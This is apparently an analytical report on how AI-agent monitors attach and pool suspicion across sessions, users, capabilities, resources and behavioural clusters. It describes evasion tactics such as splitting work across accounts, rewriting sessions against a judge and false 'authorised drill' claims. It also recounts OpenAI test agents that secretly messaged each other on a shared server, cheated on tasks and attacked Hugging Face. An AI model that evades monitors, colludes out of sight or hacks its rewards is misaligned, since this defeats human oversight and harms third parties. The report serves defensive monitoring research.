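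The comparison on the disguised set puts the per-session judge at a disadvantage. The rewriting model received that judge's feedback and had up to six attempts to get each session past it, so the judge's losses show what an attacker can do with repeated access to the monitor's verdicts. The rewriting model did not optimise against the full-log reader or the memory. The full-log reader still lost nearly half its detections, which is more surprising, and the memory might also do worse against an attacker who targeted it directly.

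The sample is also small. Catching 19 of the 26 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54% to 86%, and catching 14 with a rate of about 35% to 71%. For this reason, Azarafrooz asks readers to treat all the results as directional. The data are also synthetic, the monitors' instructions were first drafts, and the rewriter and monitors all came from the Claude family. Another company's model might recognise disguises that Claude accepts. The ranking of the three monitors is therefore uncertain, but the disguised attacks show that a session-only record can miss an attack completely.

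Reading sessions together also creates a weakness. Azarafrooz describes attackers who finish an attack and then open another session to tell the monitor that it was an authorised drill. The monitor can't verify this from the messages alone, and if it believes the claim, it may withdraw a correct alarm. A monitor that judges sessions separately would already have judged the attack before the claim appeared. Whichever method it uses, a company should not let anything the suspected party writes later clear an alarm without outside confirmation.

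A small memory like the one in the benchmark could preserve some of the advantages of session records. When a session ends, the monitor could keep only a few unusual messages to compare with later ones. It would store much less personal history than a full log, though more than a session-only record, and a mistaken alarm could affect later work.

The benchmark also makes one part of the job easier than it would be in practice. Each scenario arrives as a ready-made group of sessions, so the monitors never have to decide which sessions belong together. A company could keep a record for each declared task, which would cover Omar's backup job even if he opened a new session for every step. But Omar could also give each step a different task name. (Someone who uses several accounts creates a further problem, because even the user's name no longer connects the sessions.)

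Sessions that belong to the same piece of work often share material, even when their names differ. Azarafrooz points out that files, database entries and saved notes can carry one session's results into another, often with no record of their origin. If the agent's software recorded which session produced each file, the monitor could bring back that session's suspicion points whenever a new session used the file.

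## Attaching suspicion to a capability or a resource

A monitor can keep records on things that suspects use, such as a file that links two suspicious sessions, as well as on users, agents and tasks. The record may cover a *capability*, which is a kind of action or knowledge that a company can allow or withhold separately, such as offensive security work. It may also cover a *resource*, which is something that people and agents act on or share, such as a database. In the invented company's log, outbound traffic had the highest total of any capability and the customer database had the highest of any resource. Both totals combined points from Dana's work and Omar's.

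### Restricting only the doubtful work

The main advantage of a capability record is that it lets a company respond proportionately. Suppose a monitor flags 100 users over their security work, which makes up a tenth of what each user does, and five of them are attackers. If the company suspends all 100 accounts, 95 innocent people lose all their work. If it suspends only security work, they lose a tenth of it, and the attackers still lose the capability they wanted. This helps much less for someone whose whole job is security.

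A record like this usually covers one user's security work, so its key combines a user and a capability. It also keeps unrelated work from hiding the evidence. Suppose a user does four suspicious security tasks worth 3 points each, with 20 translations in between, and the monitor subtracts 0.25 points for each translation because nothing bad happened. The user's total ends at 7 and never reaches a threshold of 10. A record of the security work alone reaches 12. The translations shouldn't have raised or lowered the total, because attackers and other users translate contracts in much the same way.

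OpenAI runs extra checks on requests about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users with a blocked security request to focus on finding or fixing a weakness and leave out unnecessary details of how to exploit it. It advises users with a blocked biology request to focus on safety or prevention and leave out unnecessary procedures. A notice that a check is running doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, so a monitor that adds up suspicion points over time should give such a notice few, if any.

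The temporary suspensions described earlier cover the models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity, and a model isn't quite the same as a capability. Losing a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber should have little effect on a user's work outside security, but losing a general-purpose model with the same rating would stop the translations too.

In OpenAI's reviewed programme for security work, approval for Daybreak Blue access similarly applies only to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. Daybreak Red access needs separate approval. These restrictions mean more paperwork, but they limit what a thief could do with a stolen approval.

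Approvals matter because a capability record shows what someone is doing but not why. After attackers broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse their actions with commercial AI models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The company had to run an openly available model on its own computers instead.

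The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, and the outside researchers who investigated them had the same difficulty. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that cybersecurity classifiers initially hindered their work. OpenAI then let them use its model without the classifiers, and they call this access crucial. Restrictions on security work can easily hinder defenders most, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one.

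Social media companies have tried both counting violations separately for each policy and counting them together. Under rules that YouTube introduced in 2023, a creator's first violation normally brings a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a course on the policy and doesn't break it again. Breaking the same policy within those 90 days brings a strike, but breaking a different one brings only another warning. Strikes add up across policies, and YouTube removes a channel that gets three within 90 days. These rules allow for honest mistakes in more than one area while preventing persistent offenders from starting afresh in each.

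Facebook's rules of the same year counted most ordinary violations together and usually began restricting an account at the seventh. The most serious violations, such as those involving terrorism or child exploitation, still brought immediate penalties. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed the mosque shootings in Christchurch, Facebook also began to suspend people from live video for breaking its most serious rules, even in an ordinary post. When the violation was in an ordinary post, the company restricted a more dangerous capability than the one that had raised the concern. But all these rules count violations the platform has already ruled on. An AI monitor's evidence is usually much weaker, so the monitor would need more evidence before imposing similar penalties.

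### Projects that need several capabilities

Dana's nine points show how separate capability records can fail. Five came from outbound traffic, two from the use of credentials and two from database queries. A plan to steal customer names might well need all three: a password to get in, a query to read the table and an upload to take the names away. With a threshold of eight, none of Dana's capability records would raise an alarm, although her user record would.

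Keeping a separate record for each capability multiplies the limit, just as having several accounts does. If each record has a threshold of ten points, a user with records on five capabilities could accumulate almost 50 points without reaching any threshold. Opening extra accounts takes some effort, but most projects, good or bad, use several capabilities anyway, so a thief could stay below every threshold without trying to.

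Deliberately dividing a task makes this worse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the group behind the Claude espionage campaign mentioned earlier divided its work among several Claude agents. The parts of a task divided this way may involve different capabilities as well as different agents.

One remedy is for the monitor to add up Dana's points across all capabilities, and for the company to restrict only the capability that contributed most once the total passes the threshold, in this case outbound traffic. That would stop the theft at its last step and let Dana continue with the login page. The combined total needs a higher threshold than the separate totals because it also collects more false alerts, and with a threshold of 12, the monitor would miss Dana again. The monitor could instead give extra points when an agent combines capabilities in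 a dangerous way, such as by reading the whole customer table and then uploading a file. Somebody would have to think of these combinations in advance, or the monitor would have to be good enough to recognise them.

### Many actors and one target

A record kept on a resource contains evidence about everyone who uses that resource. This helps most when many actors each do very little, as in attacks on login pages. Suppose a website allows ten wrong passwords an hour from any one source and ten an hour against any one account. The table shows four ways 500 wrong guesses might arrive in an hour.

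| Where the guesses come from and go | Highest count for a source | Highest count for an account | Count for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, one account | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 sources, one account | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| One source, 500 accounts | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 500 sources, 500 accounts | 1 | 1 | 500 |

The limit per source misses guesses that come from many sources, and the limit per account misses a single guess against each of many accounts. When the guesses are spread over both, only the site's total is unusual, so Javed and Paxson counted failures for a whole site. The account and the site are both resources, but attaching suspicion to the site is much coarser.

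A resource can also reveal the common origin of many separate problems. Banks often learn that a thief has copied a card only when its owner reports a purchase they didn't make. The card's record shows the fraud but not where the thief got the number. Analysts therefore search the earlier purchases on all the affected cards for a shared merchant, a method called common-point-of-purchase analysis.

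The merchant has to be more common among the defrauded cards than among cards in general. Suppose a bank has issued a million cards and 200 of them are used fraudulently in a month. If 120 of the 200 owners had shopped at a supermarket chain, that is no evidence against the chain when 60% of all the bank's customers shop there. But suppose 30 of them had bought fuel at a petrol station that only 0.5% of customers use. We would expect about one by chance. The bank can then replace the cards of the other 4,970 customers who bought fuel there, before a thief uses them. The station's owner may be innocent, since somebody else may have tampered with the card reader.

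A monitor could trace misbehavior to a shared source by listing the files, web pages and shared notes that the flagged agents had read beforehand, then looking for one that other agents rarely read. This might expose a poisoned document that had affected one agent at each of 30 companies, none of which had reason to suspect more than a glitch. The monitor would also need logs of what harmless agents read, or it would keep flagging sources that most agents use.

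Privacy researchers go further and limit the total use of a resource even when nobody is under suspicion. An organisation that answers questions about personal data can add random noise to its answers so they reveal little about any one person. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much an answer can still reveal. An answer has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any set of possible answers by a factor of at most e^*ε*. These losses add up, so two answers with losses of 0.2 and 0.3 have a combined loss of at most 0.5, even if the analyst chose the second question after seeing the first answer.

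The losses are on the same logarithmic scale as the suspicion scores used earlier. A loss of 0.5 lets an analyst shift the odds that a particular person is in the data by a factor of at most 1.65. If 20 analysts each have their own budget of 0.5 and pool their answers, the combined limit is 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 and gives almost no protection. The data's owner should therefore count every answer against a single budget for the dataset, whoever asked the question. If that budget is 0.5, all 20 analysts together can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.65.

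Giving each analyst a separate budget makes sense only if the data owner can trust the analysts not to share their answers. The budget also shouldn't refill over time, because the analysts still have the old answers. Even tracking the budget by dataset can be too narrow, since someone who appears in two datasets loses some privacy through each.

The same reasoning applies to agents that read confidential data. If a company lets each session read up to a tenth of the customer table, ten sessions can read all of it without breaking the rule. The company could detect this by keeping one record of all reads of the table instead of a separate record for each session. Agents that share a memory are much like analysts who pool their answers, so the company should assume that whatever one agent reads is available to the others.

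### Busy resources and deliberate lockouts

Busy resources accumulate harmless alerts, just as busy users do. If 1% of tasks set off a false alert, 5,000 daily tasks on a customer database will produce about 50 a day, while ten daily tasks on an archive will produce one every ten days. The monitor should therefore compare each resource's alert count with its usual count, as card analysts do with merchants.

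Even then, a few real attacks could go unnoticed among the database's false alerts, as they could in a record shared by many copies of an agent. A narrower key may help. For example, a record on just the table of bank details leaves out most of the harmless queries. The monitor could also count something rarer than alerts, such as agents using the table for the first time.

A resource record also creates a new way to do harm, because anyone who can trigger alerts on a resource may be able to get it locked. If a website locks an account after a few wrong passwords, a stranger can shut out its owner. NIST, the US standards agency, tells websites to allow at most 100 consecutive failures on an account, a limit high enough to make accidental lockouts rare. It also suggests gentler measures, such as longer waits between attempts. A privacy budget has a similar weakness, since one analyst can use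 it up for everyone else.

The best protection is a mild penalty, such as requiring approval only for large exports and for agents that haven't used the database before. An attacker could still cause some delay, and the rule would do little about a hijacked agent that had used the database before. But the attacker would find it much harder to shut down the whole company by making one database look suspicious.

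### The message board at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the resource view because hundreds of agents converged on one shared server and then on one company. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but they all had access to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages.

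Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the agents had used part of the server as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, 2026. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

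OpenAI has described several occasions on which its staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed | The board's existence wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
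| July 5 | An unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover, after the server had failed | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and tightened access, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity connected with the server's access roles | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, a day later, connected its agents to the attack |

All four warnings involved the same server. Keeping a record of warnings for that server might have helped people connect them sooner, though this is an inference, not a finding of either investigation. On July 5, the record would have shown that this was the third warning in about six weeks and that agents had been messaging each other in both earlier cases. The people who approved the restart might then have asked what the agents were doing as well as how to repair the server.

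The events of June 27 count against this inference. Responders had already found the message board, but the run continued. A fuller record helps only if the people who read it recognise the danger, and the on-call staff apparently did not recognise it at that point.

Rebuilding the server raises the same problem as replacing an agent's model. When OpenAI closed the route that the agents had used to take over the server, it also wiped the old message board, but agents started a new board on the rebuilt server on July 8. A monitor that treated the rebuilt server as a new resource would have discarded the old warnings just when they were most useful, because repairing a resource can remove a weakness but doesn't change the agents that exploited it.

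OpenAI later responded to the evidence about the server by restricting models and tasks too, which seems right when the fault may lie in any of them. On July 20 it disabled 311 of the server's repositories that agents had used for messages, and it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved. It is now developing tools that can halt tests by type of workload, agent or task.

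A record on the new message board might have raised the alarm in time. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. This was roughly two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so even a few messages between them should have been enough for an alert. It is again an inference that anyone would have noticed, and it depends on how much of the server the record covered. Tens of thousands of agents had good reasons to use the server, and their ordinary activity could have hidden the messages.

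In the part of the server that contained the board, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the entries, leaving aside the messages themselves, looked like ordinary use. Most of the rest seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tasks. A record on that part alone would have been diluted little by ordinary use, at least by July 20, when OpenAI copied the entries. But OpenAI would have had to keep a record on every part of the server, because nobody could have known in advance where the agents would meet.

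A resource record works even when the monitor can't tell the actors apart. Before the rebuild, many of OpenAI's agents shared a login for the server, so a record on that login would also have mixed their activity together. With either record, the monitor would have needed other evidence to identify the agents responsible.

Records on individual agents might have been enough just to detect the attack. The messages and files average about 58 per agent, so most of the evidence wasn't spread especially thin. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring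 using what it learned from the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the safeguards. Still, the missing monitors look like a bigger failure than the choice of what to attach suspicion to.

The investigation offers firmer evidence that a resource helps identify which agents took part. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the message board's location and found 1,196 that mentioned it. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their full collection of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

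A search for the board will find the agents that used it, but not necessarily everyone involved in the wider misconduct. Some agents communicated elsewhere, including on an earlier board on the same server and through outside services. The investigators believe these channels carried a small minority of the messages.

The board was also where the agents met, but it wasn't why they went looking for help. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Card analysts make the same comparison with merchants instead of tasks. The difference suggests that impossible tasks were an important cause, which a record on the server alone would not have shown.

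As the target, Hugging Face was well placed to see the combined actions of many agents. Some of those actions may have looked fairly mild. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, with some caution. Hugging Face credits its discovery of the intrusion to a system that correlated separate security signals. According to the company's later timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together at the time.

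These accounts are compatible if the correlation came late, and they support keeping a record on the target. An earlier alarm might not have stopped the attack, because Hugging Face would also have had to respond quickly, and much of the attack took place over a weekend.

Shared resources eventually connected the two companies' investigations. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face had no list of OpenAI's agents to compare with its logs, but both companies could recognise the same stolen credentials.

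## Grouping by behaviour and keeping several records at once

The keys discussed so far, such as a username, an agent's ID or the name of a database, are all known before anything goes wrong. If fifty accounts each do a small part of one harmful project, all they have in common may be something as broad as writing code, which thousands of innocent users also do. A monitor can look for such a project by grouping similar activity, whoever it comes from. It can also enter each event on several records, so choosing the right key matters less.

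### A monitor that forms its own groups

Dividing work among accounts defeats monitors that see one context at a time. Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that attaches suspicion to a *cluster*, a group of sessions or accounts whose behaviour is alike, whatever identity they declare. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
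2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, even if they use different words.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
4. The monitor ranks the suspicious requests in the cluster and adds up the *k* highest scores.
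5. If that sum passes a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

Adding only the highest scores protects against dilution. Suppose *k* is 3 and a cluster contains 200 requests. Three score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other 197 score 0.05. The average is below 0.06, which looks harmless, but the top three add up to 1.6. More low-scoring requests would not change that sum. The 50-item memory in CSTM-Bench probably did well for a similar reason.

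The language model is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. Most requests never reach the language model. The monitor compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every past conversation, so about 99% of the traffic has almost no extra delay.

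A monitor can sometimes use message logs to link sessions instead of guessing from similarity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) considers a lead agent that hands out parts of a task to sub-agents. Each request the lead agent sends is also the instruction a sub-agent receives, so a company with both logs can match the messages and join the sessions exactly. If some of the sub-agents belong to somebody else, the company sees only its own side of the exchange. Clustering is most useful when a monitor has all the sessions but no record of what connects them.

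### Results in heavy traffic

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among harmless conversations with coding and web agents, using 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. A false positive was a harmless conversation in which the monitor refused something. Both monitors used the same small language model from 2025.

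| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the heavier traffic, the clusters raised the share of campaigns caught by about 11 percentage points at the same false-positive rate, or caught the same share with fewer than half the false positives. They also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

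False positives are still a serious problem. One of these mixtures had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations, and at 4.30%, in about 1,170. Even if it also refused a request in every harmful conversation, only about 40% of the conversations with a refusal would be harmful at the lower rate. That may be accurate enough for refusing a single request, but not for closing an account.

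Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This may be partly because the method adds up each cluster's three highest scores. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above 0.5 by mistake. A cluster of 100 harmless requests will contain about one such request, but a cluster of 1,000 will contain about ten, enough to fill the top three places. The monitor then has to raise its threshold, and so misses some real attacks. A large AI provider could easily have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the gain there might be small.

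The harmless traffic also came mostly from ordinary coding and web tasks, whereas real traffic includes people whose innocent work closely resembles an attack. If thirty students on a security course do the same exercise in the same week, their accounts will produce a tight cluster of suspicious requests, much as one attacker with thirty accounts would. The experiment treated hacking exercises as forbidden, so it couldn't measure how often the monitor would mistake such students for an attacker.

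### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see the score and cluster it gave each request. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs and found two weaknesses.

Pieces of one attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, just as an attack can be split across accounts, and this delayed the review. The monitor now checks a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters for too long and caused many false positives. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious examples.

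The clusters also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, and it can work within a single conversation. But people who write jailbreaks try many similar variants, often under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Activity within the same conversation also helped at first, but made little further difference after a few thousand words.

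Some attackers tried to mislead the language model with false approvals, and the monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). That figure probably isn't a good estimate for real use, because the monitor kept changing and the attackers knew much more about it than outsiders would. Brown and colleagues expect that an attacker who works very hard at disguise could still complete part of a task.

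### Fraud rings on Facebook

Social networks were grouping accounts by behaviour long before AI agents. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe how Facebook looked for fake Likes, which spammers sell to people who want their pages to seem popular. Accounts are hard to get, so a spammer uses the same ones for many customers. CopyCatch looks for a group of at least *n* accounts that have all Liked the same *m* pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a set period. (In practice it also includes accounts that match on most of the pages.)

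Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper illustrates the method with limits of 20 accounts, 5 pages and one week. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers with one page each. Without a group limit, each account could Like every page, giving 100,000 Likes. With the limit, the spammer can safely use all the accounts on four pages but only 19 accounts on each of the other 96, which gives 5,824 Likes. An extra account then adds only four Likes, whereas it would add its full allowance if each account had its own record.

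Waiting doesn't help the spammer much either. CopyCatch gives each page its own one-week period, so if the accounts Like four pages together in January, Liking a fifth together in July still completes the pattern. With a single period for the whole group, the earlier Likes would have stopped counting after a few quiet weeks. The calculation covers only a simple strategy, and a cleverer one might do better. Finding the best strategy was related to a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2013.

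Facebook's staff examined 22 randomly chosen clusters in February 2013 and found that all of them were fraudulent, but only five used fake accounts. The other 17 used malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or tricks to act through real people's accounts. Most of the flagged accounts may therefore have belonged to victims, so even perfect evidence that a group is fraudulent can be poor evidence that its members are to blame. Facebook suited its penalty to this uncertainty by removing some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopping them from Liking pages for a month, without closing them.

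*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a later system that also covers logins, photo uploads, app installations and Instagram follows. Two actions match if they involve the same target or the same internet address and happen within a set time, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If each account acts ten times in a week and eight of the actions match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts above a certain similarity, and accounts connected by a chain of links form one cluster.

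It calculates similarity separately for each activity. Accounts that work together to upload spam photos may have nothing else in common, so comparing everything they do would make the shared behaviour harder to detect.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the accounts were malicious, a category that included hijacked accounts. For each activity where an earlier method was available for comparison, that method had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

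Two precautions help explain the accuracy. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, and it undid only actions that matched an action by every other account in the cluster. The owner of a hijacked account could therefore keep most of their own Likes and photos.

A minimum of 200 accounts would be far too high for many attacks with AI agents. One fake Like is worth almost nothing, so a fraud ring has to repeat the same action many times. Copying a model's abilities also takes a huge number of requests, so similar methods could work well against the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. But someone who divides a break-in among ten accounts may need to carry out each step only once. To find that person, a monitor has to look at much smaller groups, and small groups of innocent users resemble each other by chance far more often than groups of 200 do.

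### Letting the data choose the level

A monitor that keeps records at several levels also has to decide which level to act on. Network engineers have this problem with internet addresses. A flood of traffic may come from one address, a block of 256 neighbouring addresses or a much larger block, and the engineers don't know in advance which to restrict.

Several papers solve this by looking for *hierarchical heavy hitters*. *Hierarchical Heavy Hitters with the Space Saving Algorithm* (2011) and *Memento* (2018) define these through a search that starts with single addresses and reports every one whose traffic reaches a threshold. The search then moves up to small blocks of addresses, leaves out traffic from the addresses already reported, and reports every block whose remaining traffic reaches the threshold. It repeats this with larger and larger blocks until it reaches the one that contains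 every address.

The same procedure works for suspicion points. Suppose in another week at the invented company, Dana has three sessions with 12, 3 and 2 points. Omar has three sessions with 4 points each, and six colleagues have 1 point each. The threshold is 10 points.

| Key | All points | Points not yet reported | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's worst session | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Dana | 17 | 5 | No |
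| Omar | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| The company | 35 | 11 | Yes |

Omar's points are spread over three sessions, so the monitor reports Omar. Dana has more points in total, but most of them come from one session, so the monitor reports only that session. The company still has 11 points left over from Dana and the six colleagues. These points may come from a faulty detection rule that affects everyone.

If the monitor had compared every total with the threshold, it would also have reported Dana, on nearly the same evidence it used to report the session. Leaving out points that have already been reported also limits the number of reports. Each report uses at least 10 points, so 35 points can produce at most three reports.

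This method would need some changes to work for tracking suspicion. The papers usually set the threshold as a share of all traffic, but a monitor that did this would report trivial events in a quiet week. A threshold set at a fixed number of points is safer, with a higher number for coarse keys.

Exact results also require a lot of memory, so practical versions estimate the totals. *Constant Time Updates in Hierarchical Heavy Hitters* (2017) still requires that, apart from a small chance of error, no unreported block has more unreported traffic than the threshold.

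The greater difficulty is that the things a monitor can attach suspicion to don't form a single hierarchy. A session belongs to a user and a user to a company, but Dana's query also belongs to the customer database, which isn't part of Dana or the session. Network traffic has a milder form of this problem because each packet has both a sender and a destination. In the version of *Memento* that uses both, each packet falls into 25 combinations of sender and destination blocks. A group of accounts from many companies would still not show up below the top level unless the monitor also tracked clusters.

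### How security products add up alerts

Corporate security products already keep several records on the same activity. Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* describes separate scores for users, computers and services, based on the last 30 days of alerts. If a company has linked several identities as a group, Elastic also scores all their alerts together while keeping the individual scores.

Splunk applies different rules to the same record. One rule creates a case if a user or computer scores more than 100 points within 24 hours. Another creates a case if alerts from the past seven days come from at least four sources and cover at least three attacker tactics, such as stealing passwords and copying data out. A slow attack could trigger the second rule without scoring more than 100 points in a day.

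The products differ greatly in how they combine alerts. Splunk's 24-hour rule uses a plain sum. The formula in Google's *Risk Analytics overview* takes the highest score and adds 20% of the sum of the others, unless the customer changes the percentage. Elastic's page gives an example instead of a formula, in which alerts of 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21 produce a score of 36.16. That result fits a rule that sorts the alerts from highest to lowest, divides the *i*-th by *i*^1.5, adds them up and divides the sum by 2.612:

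(70 + 45/2.83 + 21/5.20 + 21/8 + 21/11.18) / 2.612 = 36.16.

The number 2.612 is the sum of 1/*i*^1.5 over an infinite list of alerts. It is a value of the Riemann zeta function, and the developer's note *Identifying "At-Risk" Entities* lists that function among the feature's components.

The formulas can give different answers about who is more suspicious. The table compares those five alerts with twenty mild ones. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

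| Alerts on the record | Splunk's sum | Google's formula | Elastic's apparent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21 | 178 | 91.6 | 36.2 |
| Twenty alerts of 21 | 420 | 100.8 | 17.4 |

The plain sum puts the twenty mild alerts far ahead, Google's formula puts them slightly ahead, and Elastic's puts them well behind. With Elastic's formula, a record that contains only 21-point alerts cannot score above 21, however many there are. This keeps false alerts from adding up against busy users, but it also loses much of the benefit of pooling, because a patient wrongdoer who triggers only mild alerts will stay near the bottom of the scale.

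A plain sum suits independent alerts, and a steep discount suits alerts with a common cause. Splunk's newer score combines both ideas in a weighted average of five quantities, including the plain sum, the highest single score and a sum of the highest score from each detection rule. If one broken rule fires a thousand times, it counts once in that last sum, but all thousand alerts still inflate the plain sum.

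Sematext's *Risk Scores & Priorities* describes a similar discount in a monitor for AI agents. The product scores each event and then the whole session, up to a maximum of 100. Each risky event adds less as the session's score approaches 100, so a long session with many minor events rarely reaches the top of the range.

Some products also raise the scores of important people. In Elastic's example, the user has a role with extreme impact, which raises the score from 36.16 to 53.11. Splunk suggests that an analyst might multiply an administrator's scores by 1.5. This is reasonable when analysts are deciding which case to examine first, since an administrator can do more damage. But it misleads anyone who reads the score as a measure of guilt, because the administrator will look guiltier than a colleague who did the same thing.

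### Partial pooling

None of these formulas accounts for how much harmless work a record also covers. Suppose a company's agents normally set off one flag per 100 tasks. A new agent sets off two flags in its first ten tasks, and an older agent has 20 flags in 100 tasks. Both have a rate of 20%, but the new agent may have been unlucky. About 0.4% of harmless agents would set off at least two flags in ten tasks, so a company with 1,000 new agents should expect about four such cases. A harmless agent would almost never set off 20 flags in 100 tasks.

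*Partial pooling* combines each agent's own history with what is normal for the group. A simple version gives every agent an imaginary history of one flag in 100 tasks and then adds its real history:

estimated rate = (1 + flags) / (100 + tasks).

The new agent's estimated rate is 3/110, or 2.7%, and the older one's is 21/200, or 10.5%. An agent's own rate has a weight of 9% after ten tasks and 50% after 100, and the group's rate makes up the rest. An agent with no history starts at the group's rate of 1%. The monitor can therefore use both records instead of judging each agent entirely by itself or treating them all as one.

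The length of the imaginary history matters a lot. If it were only 0.1 flags in ten tasks, still a rate of 1%, the new agent would get 2.1/20, or 10.5%, as high as the older agent in the first calculation. A long history suits nearly identical agents, because an unusual result is then probably luck, while a short one suits agents with different instructions and tools. A company can estimate the right length from how much its agents have differed in the past, but one with few agents will mostly have to guess.

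Partial pooling can also produce estimates that are too low. If a wrongdoer discarded each agent after ten tasks and two flags, no agent's estimate would rise above 2.7%. But twenty such agents would give the user a record of 40 flags in 200 tasks, and the same formula would put the user at 41/300, or 13.7%. So this method works best when the monitor keeps records at more than one level. An average is also the wrong measure for very serious acts. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, the monitor should respond without waiting for the results of the agent's next 90 tasks.

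Grouping can also make an innocent agent look worse. If the agents in one deployment average five flags in 100 tasks, the new agent's estimate rises from 2.7% to 7/110, or 6.4%, although its own behaviour is the same. The higher estimate is right if a bad update has affected the whole deployment, but unfair if a few faulty agents have raised the average.

### Restricting one action

Shajari's authorisation scheme shows how a company could act on one record without withdrawing all of an agent's permissions. The agent's owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, the scheme lists what the agent may do now, with separate entries for permitted actions, resources, size limits, required approvals and so on. It also stores which evidence supports each permission. If a test of the agent's uploads no longer applies, the scheme rechecks the permissions that relied on that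 test and leaves the others unchanged. New evidence can restore a permission, but never beyond the ceiling.

The scheme treats the conditions for a single action separately from the agent's overall authority. Suppose Dana's agent may upload files, but each upload of customer data needs a manager's approval. If one approval has expired, the scheme can refuse that upload without changing the agent's overall authority. A monitor could handle suspicion the same way. One upload to an unfamiliar address would be a reason to hold that upload, while a series of them might justify requiring approval for every upload.

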